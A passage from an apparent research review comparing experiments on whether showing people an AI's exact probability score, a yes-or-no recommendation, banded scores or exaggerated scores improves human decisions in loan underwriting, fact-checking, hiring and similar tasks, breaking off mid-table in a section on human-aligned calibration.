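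Dreyfuss and Hoong also appear to have made a mistake in describing some of these groups' results. They write that men and women were about equally accurate without AI, at 64–65%, and that experienced specialists were 8 percentage points more accurate than inexperienced ones. In the simple averages, women were 69.7% accurate and men 65.3%, and the gap by experience was 1 point. The figures in the text match the regressions' intercepts, which describe accuracy on a single reference application rather than across all applications.

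The last two rows of the table are more informative. Dreyfuss and Hoong asked participants for the chance that a bicycle was defective after a human inspector had flagged it, and again after an AI with the same error rate had flagged it. Participants who weighted the AI's flag more heavily than the inspector's gained nothing from seeing the yes-or-no message instead of the exact score, while the others gained several points. This pattern appears in both sets of figures and fits the theory that pooling helps people who underweight the AI.

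This evidence is still only suggestive. Based on the standard errors for the two groups, the difference between them has a standard error of about 3.4 points, twice what the paper reports, so the difference is only borderline statistically significant. The paper also uses the answer about the human inspector in its measure of base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common an outcome is. People who neglected base rates more also gained more, but because the two measures share an answer, the trial can't show which tendency matters. Answers to a separate puzzle about double-counting did not clearly predict who gained.

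### Speed and preferences

With the threshold at 50, specialists took an average of 42.6 seconds per application, about 3 seconds (7%) less than with the exact score. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.042), and Dreyfuss and Hoong did not recruit enough people to measure time reliably.

At the end, the specialists chose what help they wanted for two more decisions. The exact score was chosen by 69 people, a yes-or-no message by 45, and no AI by 35. On average, those who chose the yes-or-no message would give up 3.8 cents of the 10-cent bonus for it. Those who chose the score would give up an average of 2.5 cents for the score but 3.1 cents for a yes-or-no message, which seems inconsistent with their choice. Individual answers varied so widely that the averages are a poor measure of how much people value either kind of help.

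People's preferences also did not reliably match their performance. Half of those who had done best with one of the yes-or-no messages asked for the exact score. Ten decisions per condition are too few to show reliably which message suits someone, so the score may have been the right choice for some of them.

People who wanted a yes-or-no message could also choose its threshold, and many chose one above 50. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that this is because lenders train their staff to look for clearly good applicants more than to screen out bad ones. Since the threshold of 70 did worst in the trial, a bank that let its officers set their own thresholds could lose the benefit of the message.

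### How certain the gain is

Each participant made many decisions, but the paper does not mention clustering its standard errors by participant to account for this. Its standard error for the gain over the score is 1.7 points, the same figure you get by treating all 1,490 decisions in each condition as independent.

Clustering by person may or may not make the result less certain. Each person worked in every condition, so differences in general skill largely cancel out. But people differed in how they responded to the messages, and an unclustered standard error leaves out that variation. If the true gain varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, the standard error for the comparison on the same applications would rise from about 1.4 to 1.6 points, and the estimate of 2.9 would fall just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

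The result is also weaker for the participants whose profession was easiest to establish. Among the 96 people recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, the message with a threshold of 50 beat the score by 4.0 points overall but by only 1.8 on the same applications. Neither difference is significant at the 5% level in this smaller group. The gain over having no AI held up better, at 5.6 points on the same applications.

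The trial was smaller than first planned. The original registration, *Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2024), set a target of 300 underwriters. The AEA RCT Registry (2024), the American Economic Association's record of planned trials, shows that the researchers had widened recruitment to loan officers and "other participants" by early September, cut the target to 150 on 30 September, and raised it to 200 on 2 October. These changes came before the trial began, so the results cannot have influenced them. However, the researchers added stricter screening for Prolific participants on 21 October, while the trial was running.

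The number of applications may matter more than the number of people. The fit statistics in the paper's regressions imply that the trial used only about 50 different applications, so the specialists probably all judged the same ones, each under a different mix of conditions. On 50 applications, the AI's accuracy of 82% means 41 correct decisions, and one more mistake would lower it to 80%. The paper's standard errors do not account for how the gain might differ with another set of applications.

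All the applications also came from people who had received loans from Home Credit, since repayment is unknown for the rest. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that this would bias the comparison only if specialists responded differently to scores and yes-or-no messages for the missing applicants. They think this is possible but unlikely.

Another concern is that most specialists entered an estimate before they saw the AI's message, which could have made them stick to their own view. Dreyfuss and Hoong found no effect of the early estimate, or of the order of the information, on the average approval rate or the average final estimate. But people who stick to their own view would discount both good and bad news from the AI, which could leave both averages unchanged.

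The published figures allow a rough check on accuracy. The specialists were right in 74.9% of cases with the yes-or-no message and 69.9% with the score when they had apparently given an early estimate. In the remaining cases, fewer than 300 in each condition, they were right about 69% of the time with either. The difference between conditions in these remaining cases has a standard error of almost 4 points, so chance could easily explain the lack of improvement. Still, a bank whose officers do not write down an estimate first should not assume it would see the same gain.

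### Why a person made the decision at all

Letting the AI decide would have beaten the best message by 8 percentage points, because the specialists had no information that the AI lacked. Dreyfuss and Hoong accept this but argue that, under US law and practice as of July 2025, lenders often can't hand over the decision.

The main legal risk Dreyfuss and Hoong describe is a claim of disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a protected group. Lenders can face such claims under two federal laws, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If a regulator or an applicant challenges a decision, a lender that relied on an opaque model may struggle to explain it, whereas a person who reviewed the file can give reasons. Dreyfuss and Hoong point to a class action against Wells Fargo over a credit-scoring algorithm. The bank argues that the algorithm only sorts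 applications by risk so that experienced staff can handle the harder ones.

Mortgage lenders have another reason to keep people involved. Many sell their loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that provide software for assessing applications. A lender remains liable for selling them a loan that breaks their rules, even if the software recommended approval.

These reasons do not apply to all lending. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that algorithms already decide many credit card and car loan applications with little human involvement, and that a lender could automate more and accept the legal risk. For such a lender, the trial supports automation more than a yes-or-no message. For a lender that needs a person to decide, it suggests that letting the person overrule the AI lowers accuracy, by about 8 points in this trial.

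The trial did not reproduce the pressures that make lenders cautious. The decisions were hypothetical, a mistake cost a specialist only a 10-cent bonus, and nobody could lose a job or face a lawsuit for overruling the AI. If real officers fear blame, they may follow a "no" more often than the specialists did.

### Lending where the officer knows more

Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that an AI can now use even video of an applicant's interview, which leaves the officer with less to add. But at least one lender has brought officers back into its decisions after leaving them to an AI. *The value of Man in AI and Man* describes a company in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that lends to small businesses. Its staff made all decisions until 2020, and an AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, loan officers have decided with the AI's recommendation in front of them. The company made this change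 partly because of a government cap on interest rates and partly because it wanted to reach more clients for whom "soft" information, which is hard to record as data, might matter.

A field experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) also found that people can improve on a lending algorithm. They did so by correcting it when they disagreed with it, but only when they relied on identifiable signals instead of intuition. In such a setting, some overrides of the kind that lowered accuracy in Dreyfuss and Hoong's trial would be worth keeping, and a message that discouraged them could do harm.

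### Personal thresholds and later trials

Since the specialists responded to the AI in different ways, Dreyfuss and Hoong also estimated what would happen if each had their own threshold. They fitted a statistical model to each person's decisions, using the person's first estimates where available. Because each person made only ten decisions per condition, the model pulls its estimates for each person towards those for people with similar characteristics. They then simulated how accurately each specialist would judge 1,000 new applications at each of the three thresholds, and picked the best one for each specialist.

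The model kept the threshold at 50 for 55% of the specialists, raised it to 70 for 30% and lowered it to 30 for 15%. It predicted that accuracy would be 2.5 percentage points higher than with a threshold of 50 for everyone. A threshold of 70 could suit someone who ignores a "yes" at 50 but would follow the stronger "yes" at 70, even though that threshold causes mistakes for applicants who score between 50 and 70.

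This gain is a prediction, and there are reasons to expect the actual gain to be smaller. Choosing the best of three uncertain estimates for each person tends to favour estimates that are too high by chance. The model reduces this problem by pulling each person's estimates towards those of similar people, but this works properly only if the model describes the specialists well. The prediction also assumes that the specialists would keep responding in the same way, although their accuracy with the threshold of 50 seemed to improve in later rounds.

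*Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025) describes a second trial, planned with 200 to 300 loan specialists, to test the prediction directly. The first stage would estimate each specialist's personal threshold. In the second stage, half would receive their personal threshold, a quarter would receive the general threshold of 50, and a quarter would receive one of the messages that had worked best on average in the first stage. The experiment also includes messages with three bands, such as below 50, 50 to 70, and above 70. This design would show whether personal thresholds beat the best single rule, which is a harder test than beating the rule from the theory.

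The second stage was due to finish in June 2025, but the registration, last updated that May, contains no results. In July 2025, Dreyfuss and Hoong announced two further lines of work but reported no findings from either. One would give the human information that the AI lacks, such as an interview with the applicant, and the other would study hiring instead of lending. The interview experiment matters most for banks because it would test a yes-or-no message in a setting where they have a reason besides the law to keep a person in charge.

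## The fact-checking experiment, where the full score held its own

Fact-checkers can look things up, so they often learn something an AI doesn't know. Agarwal and colleagues studied them in a two-stage online trial in 2024. Showing them which of three bands the AI's score fell in worked as well as showing the exact score, and the estimates imply that two bands would have worked worse. But the trial did not include a two-band message, so it does not directly contradict the trial with loan specialists.

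### How the trial worked

Participants judged whether statements from FEVEROUS were true or false. FEVEROUS is a public database of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia pages and other annotators then checked. Agarwal and colleagues used 41,969 of these claims. About 65% were true, almost the same as the share of applicants who repaid in the loan trial.

The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access. For each statement, the researchers asked it "True or False" and recorded the probability that it would answer "true". They sorted the statements into 200 groups by this probability and used the share of true statements in each group as the calibrated score.

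The screen showed the statement, the AI's score, a link to a Google search and a slider on which participants entered their own probability that the statement was true. Anything above 50% counted as "true". Participants saw the correct answer before moving on. They earned 35 cents for each correct judgement, and more accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of winning another $20.

All participants came from Prolific, the website that also supplied about a quarter of the loan specialists, and roughly matched US adults in age, sex and ethnicity. In July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, always seeing the exact score. The researchers used these judgements to estimate the accuracy curve and predict how well other designs would work. In September, they tested the predictions on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each of five designs, in random order.

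The original plan, published in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024), listed four designs for the second stage and mentioned a high, medium or low message only as something to simulate. After the first stage, Agarwal and colleagues added this message, which they call "stoplight", because it would be a harder test of the accuracy-curve method. They registered the change and the exact bands in August, before the second stage began.

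### The estimated accuracy curve

In the first stage, participants did much better than the AI at some scores and worse at others. Overall, they were right in 73.5% of cases, barely more than the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI. The table gives points on the estimated curve.

| Score shown | People who see the score | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 73% | 76% |
| 0.33 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 62% | 50% |
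| 0.57 | 64% | 57% |
| 0.65 | 67% | 65% |
| 0.69 | 69% | 69% |
| 0.81 | 79% | 81% |

When the AI's score gave no indication of whether a statement was true, people were still right 62% of the time. They did worse than the AI when the score was below 0.33 or above 0.69. When they overruled a confident AI in those ranges, they were wrong more often than right.

The curve looks convex, which favours showing the exact score over any set of bands, and a statistical test did not reject convexity (p = 0.96). A slight concave bend could still have gone undetected, because Agarwal and colleagues had expected standard errors of up to 2 percentage points at individual scores.

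The curve also consists of roughly three straight pieces, so Agarwal and colleagues predicted that three well-chosen bands would do almost as well as the exact score.

### How five designs performed

The three bands covered scores below 0.40, from 0.40 to 0.67, and above 0.67. Participants saw the band's average score (24%, 57% or 81%) instead of a colour or a word.

In two other designs, the AI judged the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest. In one, people saw the exact scores of the remaining statements, which ranged from 0.33 to 0.69. In the other, the remaining statements scored between 0.40 and 0.67, and people knew only that 57% of them were true.

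| Design | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| People decide, with no AI score | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide, with three bands | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide, with the exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with no score | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with the exact score | 75.1% | 74.9% |

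The predicted accuracy with the exact score is the accuracy in the first stage, which used the same design. Participants did slightly worse with the exact score in the second stage, perhaps because they judged more statements and spent less time on each.

The exact score improved accuracy by 3.5 points over having no AI score (p < 0.001). Accuracy was 0.2 points higher with the three bands than with the exact score, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.72). Based on the published standard error, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from a loss of about 0.8 points to a gain of about 1.2.

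Each person worked under all five designs, so earlier designs could have influenced how people responded to later ones. On the first eight statements each person judged, accuracy was 74.3% with three bands and 72.1% with the exact score. This comparison avoids any influence between designs but uses only a fifth of the data. The gap falls just short of statistical significance, but it is a reason not to treat the tie between the two messages as settled.

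Letting the AI decide the statements it was confident about and showing people its exact score for the rest was 1.6 points more accurate than using the AI alone (p < 0.001). Withholding the score for the remaining statements lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is not statistically significant. Nearly all the benefit came from assigning each statement to the AI or to people, depending on which was better at judging it. People needed the score mainly when they had to judge statements on which the AI was confident.

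The accuracy-curve method also predicted that participants would be 73% accurate in the lowest band and 79% accurate in the highest, and they achieved 73% and 78%. A simpler method, which assumes that people are as accurate in each band as when they see no AI information, would have predicted 61% and 74%. The accuracy-curve method was clearly wrong only for the design without AI scores, where people did better than predicted.

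### What the curve implies for a yes-or-no message

Agarwal and colleagues plot the predicted accuracy of the best two-band message in an appendix but do not give the exact figure. It must lie between the 67.3% they predict when people know only the overall share of true statements and the 73.2% they predict for three bands.

The other published figures narrow this range. They imply that about 13% of statements fell in the lowest of the three bands, 33% in the middle and 53% in the highest. Merging the lowest two bands gives a band with an average score of about 0.48, at which people are right about 62% of the time. Combined with 79% in the highest band, this gives an overall accuracy of about 71%. Merging the highest two bands instead gives about the same overall accuracy. A better threshold might raise accuracy slightly, but a yes-or-no message would probably lower these participants' accuracy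 by one or two percentage points compared with the exact score.

The loss comes from hiding which statements the AI is unsure about. People should rely mostly on their own research when the score is 0.50 and mostly on the AI when it is 0.10. With a two-band message, they get the same advice in both cases.

People could do better than this estimate if a plain "yes" makes them follow the AI more readily than "81%" does.

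### Why people gave the AI too little weight

Someone who overrules a confident AI may distrust it or trust their own research too much. These mistakes can lead to the same decisions, so the accuracy curve does not show which one occurred. Agarwal and colleagues separated them by comparing two groups of judgements, in an analysis they had not preregistered.

The researchers first used judgements made without an AI score to work out how strong people's own evidence was. If 70% of the statements to which people gave a certain probability were true, the evidence behind those judgements justified a belief of 70%, whatever probability people had stated. The researchers then looked at judgements made with a score and matched stronger evidence with higher stated probabilities. For example, if the top tenth of people's evidence at a given score justified a belief of at least 80%, they matched it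 with the top tenth of probabilities stated at that score. From these matches, they could see how people combined their own evidence with the AI's score.

The method assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and that an AI score affects the quality of people's own evidence only by changing their measured effort. Under those assumptions, correct reasoning would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting only people's overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting only their distrust of the AI by 0.1.

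Participants were also overconfident in the probabilities they stated. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they called certainly false were true, and 16% of those they called certainly true were false. The errors were particularly large among people who had not consulted outside sources.

The researchers fitted Grether's weighting formula and found that people put a weight of 0.8 on the AI and 1.6 on their own evidence. They gave the AI half as much weight as their own evidence, as the underweighting loan officer did in the earlier examples. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment gave much less weight to both, especially the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. Comparing these two groups cannot establish this, because they did different tasks.

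A designer might try to offset underweighting by exaggerating the score. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to do this if people kept reacting to the displayed number as before. The screen would show 100% for every score of 0.75 or more and 0% for every score of 0.32 or less, and expected accuracy would be 74.7%. Once people learned what the displayed numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% for unaltered scores, because the exaggeration would still hide differences between scores but would no longer correct the bias.

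Tailoring the design to different groups of people would not have helped much either. Agarwal and colleagues divided participants by their understanding of the instructions, accuracy, effort and overconfidence. Giving each group its own bands or its own rule for automation raised predicted accuracy by at most half a point. Dreyfuss and Hoong had predicted a gain of 2.5 points for the loan specialists, but they fitted a threshold to each person, whereas Agarwal and colleagues tailored designs only to broad groups.

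### How much effort fell

People worked less when they saw the AI's score. They spent 44.6 seconds on each statement, compared with 48.3 seconds without it. They reported using an outside source for 63% of statements, down from 69%, and clicked the Google link for 37%, down from 42%.

Most of the reduction in time came when the AI was confident. People spent about 7 seconds less on statements scored above 0.75 and about 4 seconds less on those scored below 0.25. For scores in between, the reduction was about a second, which was not statistically significant.

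The reduced effort did little harm. The estimated accuracy of people's own evidence fell by 2.7 points for statements scored below 0.25, but by only 0.1 points on average over all statements. People mainly saved effort where the AI was already likely to be right. This fits the models in which a correct reasoner investigates less after a confident score.

Showing three bands instead of the exact score did not restore participants' effort. They spent almost exactly as much time and used outside sources just as often. A yes-or-no message had saved the loan specialists a little time, but they had only a short application to read and nothing to look up.

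Automation saved far more work than any change to the message. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people judged the rest with its exact scores, they spent an average of 20 seconds per statement, counting automated statements as zero. That was less than half the time they spent judging every statement with the exact score, and the results were more accurate.

### What a better AI would change

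Because many models more capable than GPT-4o have appeared since 2024, Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculations with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026. They asked the model for the probability that each of 5,000 statements was true and calibrated the answers. They then used the 2024 accuracy curve, without testing new participants, to predict how people would do with the new scores.

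| AI | AI alone | People decide with the exact score | AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with the exact score | Share left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With the stronger model, letting people decide every case would lower accuracy by about 3 points compared with the AI alone. People would still do slightly better than the AI on about one statement in seven, but involving them in those cases would add less than half a point.

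The model may be more accurate than the table suggests. The researchers examined 20 statements where it disagreed with the database's label and judged the label to be wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them.

The prediction for people is less certain because it assumes they would respond to a score from GPT-5.6 Sol as they did to the same score from GPT-4o. An AI that searches the web can read the same pages that people find through Google, so human and AI evidence would overlap more than in 2024. The accuracy curve is unreliable when that overlap is heavy. Fact-checkers might also become more like the loan specialists, who had little to add to the score and tended to count shared evidence twice. The 2024 curve would still favour the exact score over any set of bands, but it describes people whose evidence was mostly separate from the AI's.

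### Comparing the two trials

The two trials appear to give opposite answers, but they tested different coarse messages on different tasks.

| | Loan trial | Fact-checking trial, second stage |
|---|---|---|
| People | 149 loan specialists | 2,000 online participants |
| Decisions per condition | 1,490 | 16,000 |
| Residual information | None | Some |
| Coarse message | Two bands, described in words | Three bands, shown as probabilities |
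| Own estimate before the AI's message | Usually | No |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 82% | 73% |
| Accuracy with no AI | 67.8% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy with the exact score | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy with the coarse message | 73.8% | 72.5% |

Part of the difference could be chance. On the same applications, the yes-or-no message raised the loan specialists' accuracy by between 0.2 and 5.6 points. For the fact-checkers' three bands, the interval runs from −0.8 to 1.2 points. A true gain of half a point in each setting would fit both results. The fact-checking estimate is more reliable because it covers thousands of different statements, whereas the loan trial seems to have used about 50 applications.

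The loan specialists had much more room to improve than the fact-checkers. With the exact score, they were about 12 points less accurate than the AI alone, and the yes-or-no message closed between a quarter and a third of that gap. For fact-checking, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best possible combination of people's stated probabilities and the AI's scores would be right in 75.3% of cases, only 3 points more than people achieved with the exact score in the second stage. If the three bands had closed a third of this smaller gap, accuracy would have risen by 1 point, and the confidence interval does not rule out a gain of that size.

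The theory points most directly to a difference in residual information. The loan specialists had none, so a message that made them follow the AI more often was bound to help. The fact-checkers had good reason to overrule the AI when its score was near 50%, and they needed to know when that was.

The contrast is clearest at middling scores, where the exact score harmed the loan specialists and the yes-or-no message helped them most. Without a score, the fact-checkers correctly judged about 64% of statements scored from 0.40 to 0.67, and the first-stage curve implies that they do at least as well with one. The exact score therefore did no harm in this range that a yes-or-no message could correct.

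The fact-checkers would also have agreed with the AI most often after a yes-or-no message, and agreement is what matters when people have no residual information. Without residual information, the ranking could therefore have reversed even among online participants who saw only probabilities, though this is a prediction, not a measured result.

The loan specialists could double-count facts they shared with the AI, whereas the fact-checkers' evidence was mostly independent of the AI's. People who share all their evidence with the AI also have no residual information, so the two trials cannot show whether the overlap or the lack of residual information matters more. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's simulation, the yes-or-no message beat the full score only when both were present.

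The difference between professionals and amateurs seems less likely to explain the results, because both groups gave the AI too little weight relative to their own evidence. Professionals might still hold firmer opinions about a loan application than amateurs do about an unfamiliar Wikipedia fact, but neither trial gave both groups the same task.

The loan specialists saw a "yes" or "no" after reading instructions that included figures on how well the rule performed, while the fact-checkers saw a number that looked like any other score. If people discount a number but act on a "yes", only the loan trial could have shown a benefit. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that a yes-or-no message takes less mental effort to interpret than a score, and a band shown as "57%" would not have that advantage.

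A middle band is useful to people who have their own evidence, because it marks the cases where they should rely on that evidence. The loan specialists would have had little use for one, since their own evidence could not improve on the score. The difference between two bands and three might therefore explain the results only in combination with residual information.

Most loan specialists recorded an estimate before they saw the AI's message, whereas the fact-checkers saw the message before they did their research. The yes-or-no message may help only people who have already committed to a judgment, but the loan data can't show whether this is true because too few decisions lacked an early estimate.

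The trials differ most in residual information, overlap and room for improvement, and all three differences favour a yes-or-no message in lending. According to the theory, residual information is the best single explanation for the different results, but the data cannot confirm this because almost everything else also differed between the trials.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

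A single task could test most of these explanations. Online participants could judge each statement from a short passage the AI has also read. Half the participants would also receive a second passage the AI has not seen, which would give them residual information. The researchers would have to check that people with only the shared passage had nothing to add to the score, as Dreyfuss and Hoong did for the loan specialists.

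Everyone would work with five kinds of message:

- the exact score
- two bands described in words
- the same two bands shown as average probabilities
- three bands described in words
- the same three bands shown as average probabilities

If the two-band messages beat the score only among people without the second passage, residual information would be the likely reason. If "yes" beat "81%" for the same statements, the wording would matter. To test the effect of order, a random half of participants could give an estimate before the message appears.

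Such a trial would have to be large. With 16,000 judgements per condition, Agarwal and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.4 points between two messages. To have the same chance of detecting a change in that difference between the two halves, with as many judgements per condition, the change would have to be about 2 points. Ten combinations of passage and message would require 160,000 judgements, or 40 each from 4,000 people. That many loan officers would be hard to find, but a smaller group could judge the same statements with the exact score and with the worded yes-or-no message, to test whether professionals respond differently.

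## Other experiments that vary how much the AI reveals

Of the two main trials, only the one with loan specialists compared a yes-or-no message with the exact score on the same cases. None of the experiments below does so, though medical research may contain other direct comparisons. They test how people respond to a bare recommendation, which cases should get a "yes", whether to alter the score instead of hiding it, and how people use labels such as "high confidence". They can suggest why a yes-or-no message might work or fail, but not whether it leads to better decisions than a score.

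### How people respond to a bare recommendation

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), studied people who receive a recommendation without knowing how the AI arrives at it. They showed 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces each and asked for the probability that the person in each photograph was over 21. The screen then showed "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate.

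The recommendation raised people's accuracy from about 62% to 66%, although the AI alone was right 76% of the time. People left their estimates unchanged in 79% of cases. Since they disagreed with the AI in 37.5% of cases, they must have kept their own estimate in at least two-fifths of those disagreements.

Grether's weighting formula describes these responses poorly. It implies that people who are nearly certain will barely change their estimates when the AI contradicts them, but in the experiment those people changed theirs the most. On average, participants instead acted as if "More likely Over 21" meant a probability of at least 68%. They left estimates of 68% or higher alone and moved lower ones 41% of the way up to 68%. This rule, with a matching one for "More likely Under 21", captured 95% of the predictable variation in average responses, compared with 42% for the weighting formula.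 The formula described about a third of individuals better than the rule did.

Under the better rule, someone who starts at 40% moves to 51% after seeing "More likely Over 21" and changes their answer, but someone who starts at 20% reaches only 40%. The adherence range is about 38% to 56%. If people's own estimates were calibrated and independent of the AI's, the range for a correct reasoner using an AI this accurate would be about 24% to 76%.

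Reader A, the underweighting loan officer, starts at 25% and would reach only 43% under this rule, instead of the 56% you get by averaging beliefs over the possible scores. Reader A would then deny the loan, and pooling would do harm. A stronger message might move people further, but Kovach and colleagues did not vary the threshold behind the recommendation.

About half the participants in the face experiment also saw figures on the AI's accuracy, and they responded much like the rest. In the loan trial, the instructions for the yes-or-no message included similar figures, which could explain part of that message's advantage. The face experiment makes this explanation less likely, although its participants already had a roughly accurate idea of how good the AI was.

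Nobody in the face experiment saw a probability. Kovach and colleagues re-examined the data from the radiology experiment, where everyone with AI help saw exact probabilities, and found signs of a similar pattern. People may therefore respond this way to AI advice in general.

### Which cases should get a "yes"

A threshold also determines what kind of mistakes an AI makes, since a lower one produces more false alarms and fewer misses. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this balance should depend on the user. The participants were volunteers on Stall Catchers, a website where the public helps Alzheimer's research by watching videos of mouse brains and judging whether blood is flowing or stalled in the vessels. Each volunteer completed 150 trials, first alone and then with recommendations from a simulated AI. The AI had three versions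 that were equally accurate overall but made different mistakes.

The volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones. They improved when the AI rarely missed a stall, even though it raised more false alarms, because they could recognise and reject many of those alarms. Novices improved but remained less accurate than the AI, while the most skilled volunteers generally held steady or improved. The effect of the recommendations varied most among volunteers who were about as accurate as the AI.

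The simulated AIs were equally accurate by design. With a real AI, moving the threshold away from its most accurate setting makes the recommendations worse, so people's decisions have to improve enough to make up for the loss. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, found that they can.

In one experiment, 1,083 people from Prolific each made 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants. Participants knew the role an applicant wanted, while the algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type, a letter from A to E. Someone who reasoned correctly from either fact alone would make the right decision in 76% of cases, and the two facts together determined whether an applicant was good. Participants knew that all the engineers were good.

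| Algorithm | "Hire" | "Don't hire" | No recommendation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | All types | 69.5% |
| Best for all applicants | B, C, D, E | A | | 76.2% |
| Best for all applicants, with silence | D, E | A | B, C | 78.8% |
| Best for non-engineers | B, C, D | A, E | | 81.6% |
| Best for non-engineers, with silence | D | A, E | B, C | 80.1% |

Type E explains much of the difference. Three of the five type E applicants were good, so an algorithm that decided alone should hire them. But two of those three were engineers, whom participants could recognise as good without help. Only one of the three non-engineers was good, so "don't hire" was better advice for the applicants people needed help with. If followed blindly, the algorithm for non-engineers would have been right in only 72% of cases, compared with 76% for the algorithm that was best for all applicants,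 yet people did 5 percentage points better with the algorithm for non-engineers.

This result is a counterexample to the rule of thumb of using the AI-only threshold. Dreyfuss and Hoong's argument for that threshold works only if the cases in which people follow the message are typical of all cases. In the hiring game, people often overrode the algorithm for engineers, so the applicants for whom they followed it were worse than average. A bank whose officers reliably recognise one kind of good applicant could face the same problem. It should then base its threshold on how often the remaining applicants repay.

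Giving no recommendation for types B and C helped when the algorithm was designed for all applicants, but made no significant difference when it already focused on non-engineers. With the last design in the table, someone who reasoned correctly would have been right in 96% of cases, but participants were right in only 80%. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that people decided somewhat randomly and that complicated recommendations confused them. Of the 961 people who received recommendations, 376 answered at least one question about their algorithm incorrectly. The differences between designs were clearer among the other 585.

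No group saw the personality type itself. Anyone who saw it and reasoned correctly could have made the right decision every time, but the experiment does not show what real participants would have done with it.

McLaughlin and Spiess also consider an organisation that has records only of decisions people made without an AI. When the stakes are equal, their rule recommends "yes" for a kind of case if most past rejections were mistakes, and "no" if most past approvals were mistakes. Otherwise it gives no recommendation. They prove that this rule has the best worst-case result under certain assumptions, mainly that people are at least as likely to follow a recommendation that corrects a mistake as one that causes a mistake, and that the algorithm does not make people's own decisions worse. The rule would be hard for a lender to apply, because lenders do not learn whether the applicants they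 rejected would have repaid.

### Exaggerating the score instead of hiding it

A designer who thinks people underweight the AI can keep showing the score but make it more extreme. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, recognising a city from a photograph, detecting sarcasm, and judging a person's income from census data. Participants answered 32 two-option questions on a sliding scale, saw advice marked on the same scale, and could then change their answer. The advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants, which was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated.

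In the first round, with 49 to 79 people per task, participants changed their answers only about half the time. Advice raised their accuracy from 64% to 76% on paintings but only from 70% to 74% on incomes. On every task, they would have done better by copying the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to model how people respond to advice, and then searched for the most helpful way to exaggerate the advice's confidence. The exaggeration never changed which answer the advice favoured. In further experiments, people made better final predictions with the exaggerated advice than with the original.

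Exaggerating the score is an alternative to pooling because it can correct underweighting without hiding the differences between scores. Readers A and B both take the square root of the score's odds. Suppose the bank squares the odds before displaying them, so that 80% appears as 94% and 99% as 99.99%. The readers' square root then undoes the squaring, and both give the true score its correct weight. The table shows the share of correct decisions for the same two scores as before.

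| | Exact score | Pooled "yes" | Exaggerated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 66% | 74% | 74% |
| Reader B | 72% | 41% | 72% |

Exaggerating the score helps reader A as much as pooling does and avoids the harm pooling does to reader B. The bank needs to know how much the readers underweight the score, but not what is in their files. An officer with B's file who weights scores correctly would take "94%" at face value, estimate a 73% chance of repayment, and approve a loan whose true chance is 40%.

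Exaggerating a score is dishonest. If 80% of a group of applicants repay, showing "94%" for them is false, whereas "above 50%" is true of every score it covers. An officer who cites the exaggerated figure to an applicant or a regulator would be repeating a falsehood. Exaggeration also works only while officers believe the number. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the benefit for fact-checkers would vanish once they learned what the displayed numbers meant. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use.

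Telling people about the distortion may not solve the problem. In an experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people who learned that an AI's confidence was miscalibrated understood it better but trusted it less. They relied on it too little, whether it was overconfident or underconfident, and their decisions did not improve. That experiment concerned miscalibration in general, so disclosure might work differently if a designer explained that the exaggeration was meant to offset a known bias.

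### Adjusting the score to the person's own judgment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, describe a problem that can arise even if people do not underweight the score. They assume that a rational person would never switch from approval to denial because the score or their own judgment became more favourable. They prove that, for some sets of cases, a person who decides this way cannot make the best decisions with a perfectly calibrated score.

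Suppose a bank has 200 applicants, 100 with a score of 30% and 100 with a score of 80%. Before seeing the score, the officer feels either doubtful or confident about each applicant. This made-up example shows how many repay.

| Officer's first impression | Score of 30% | Score of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
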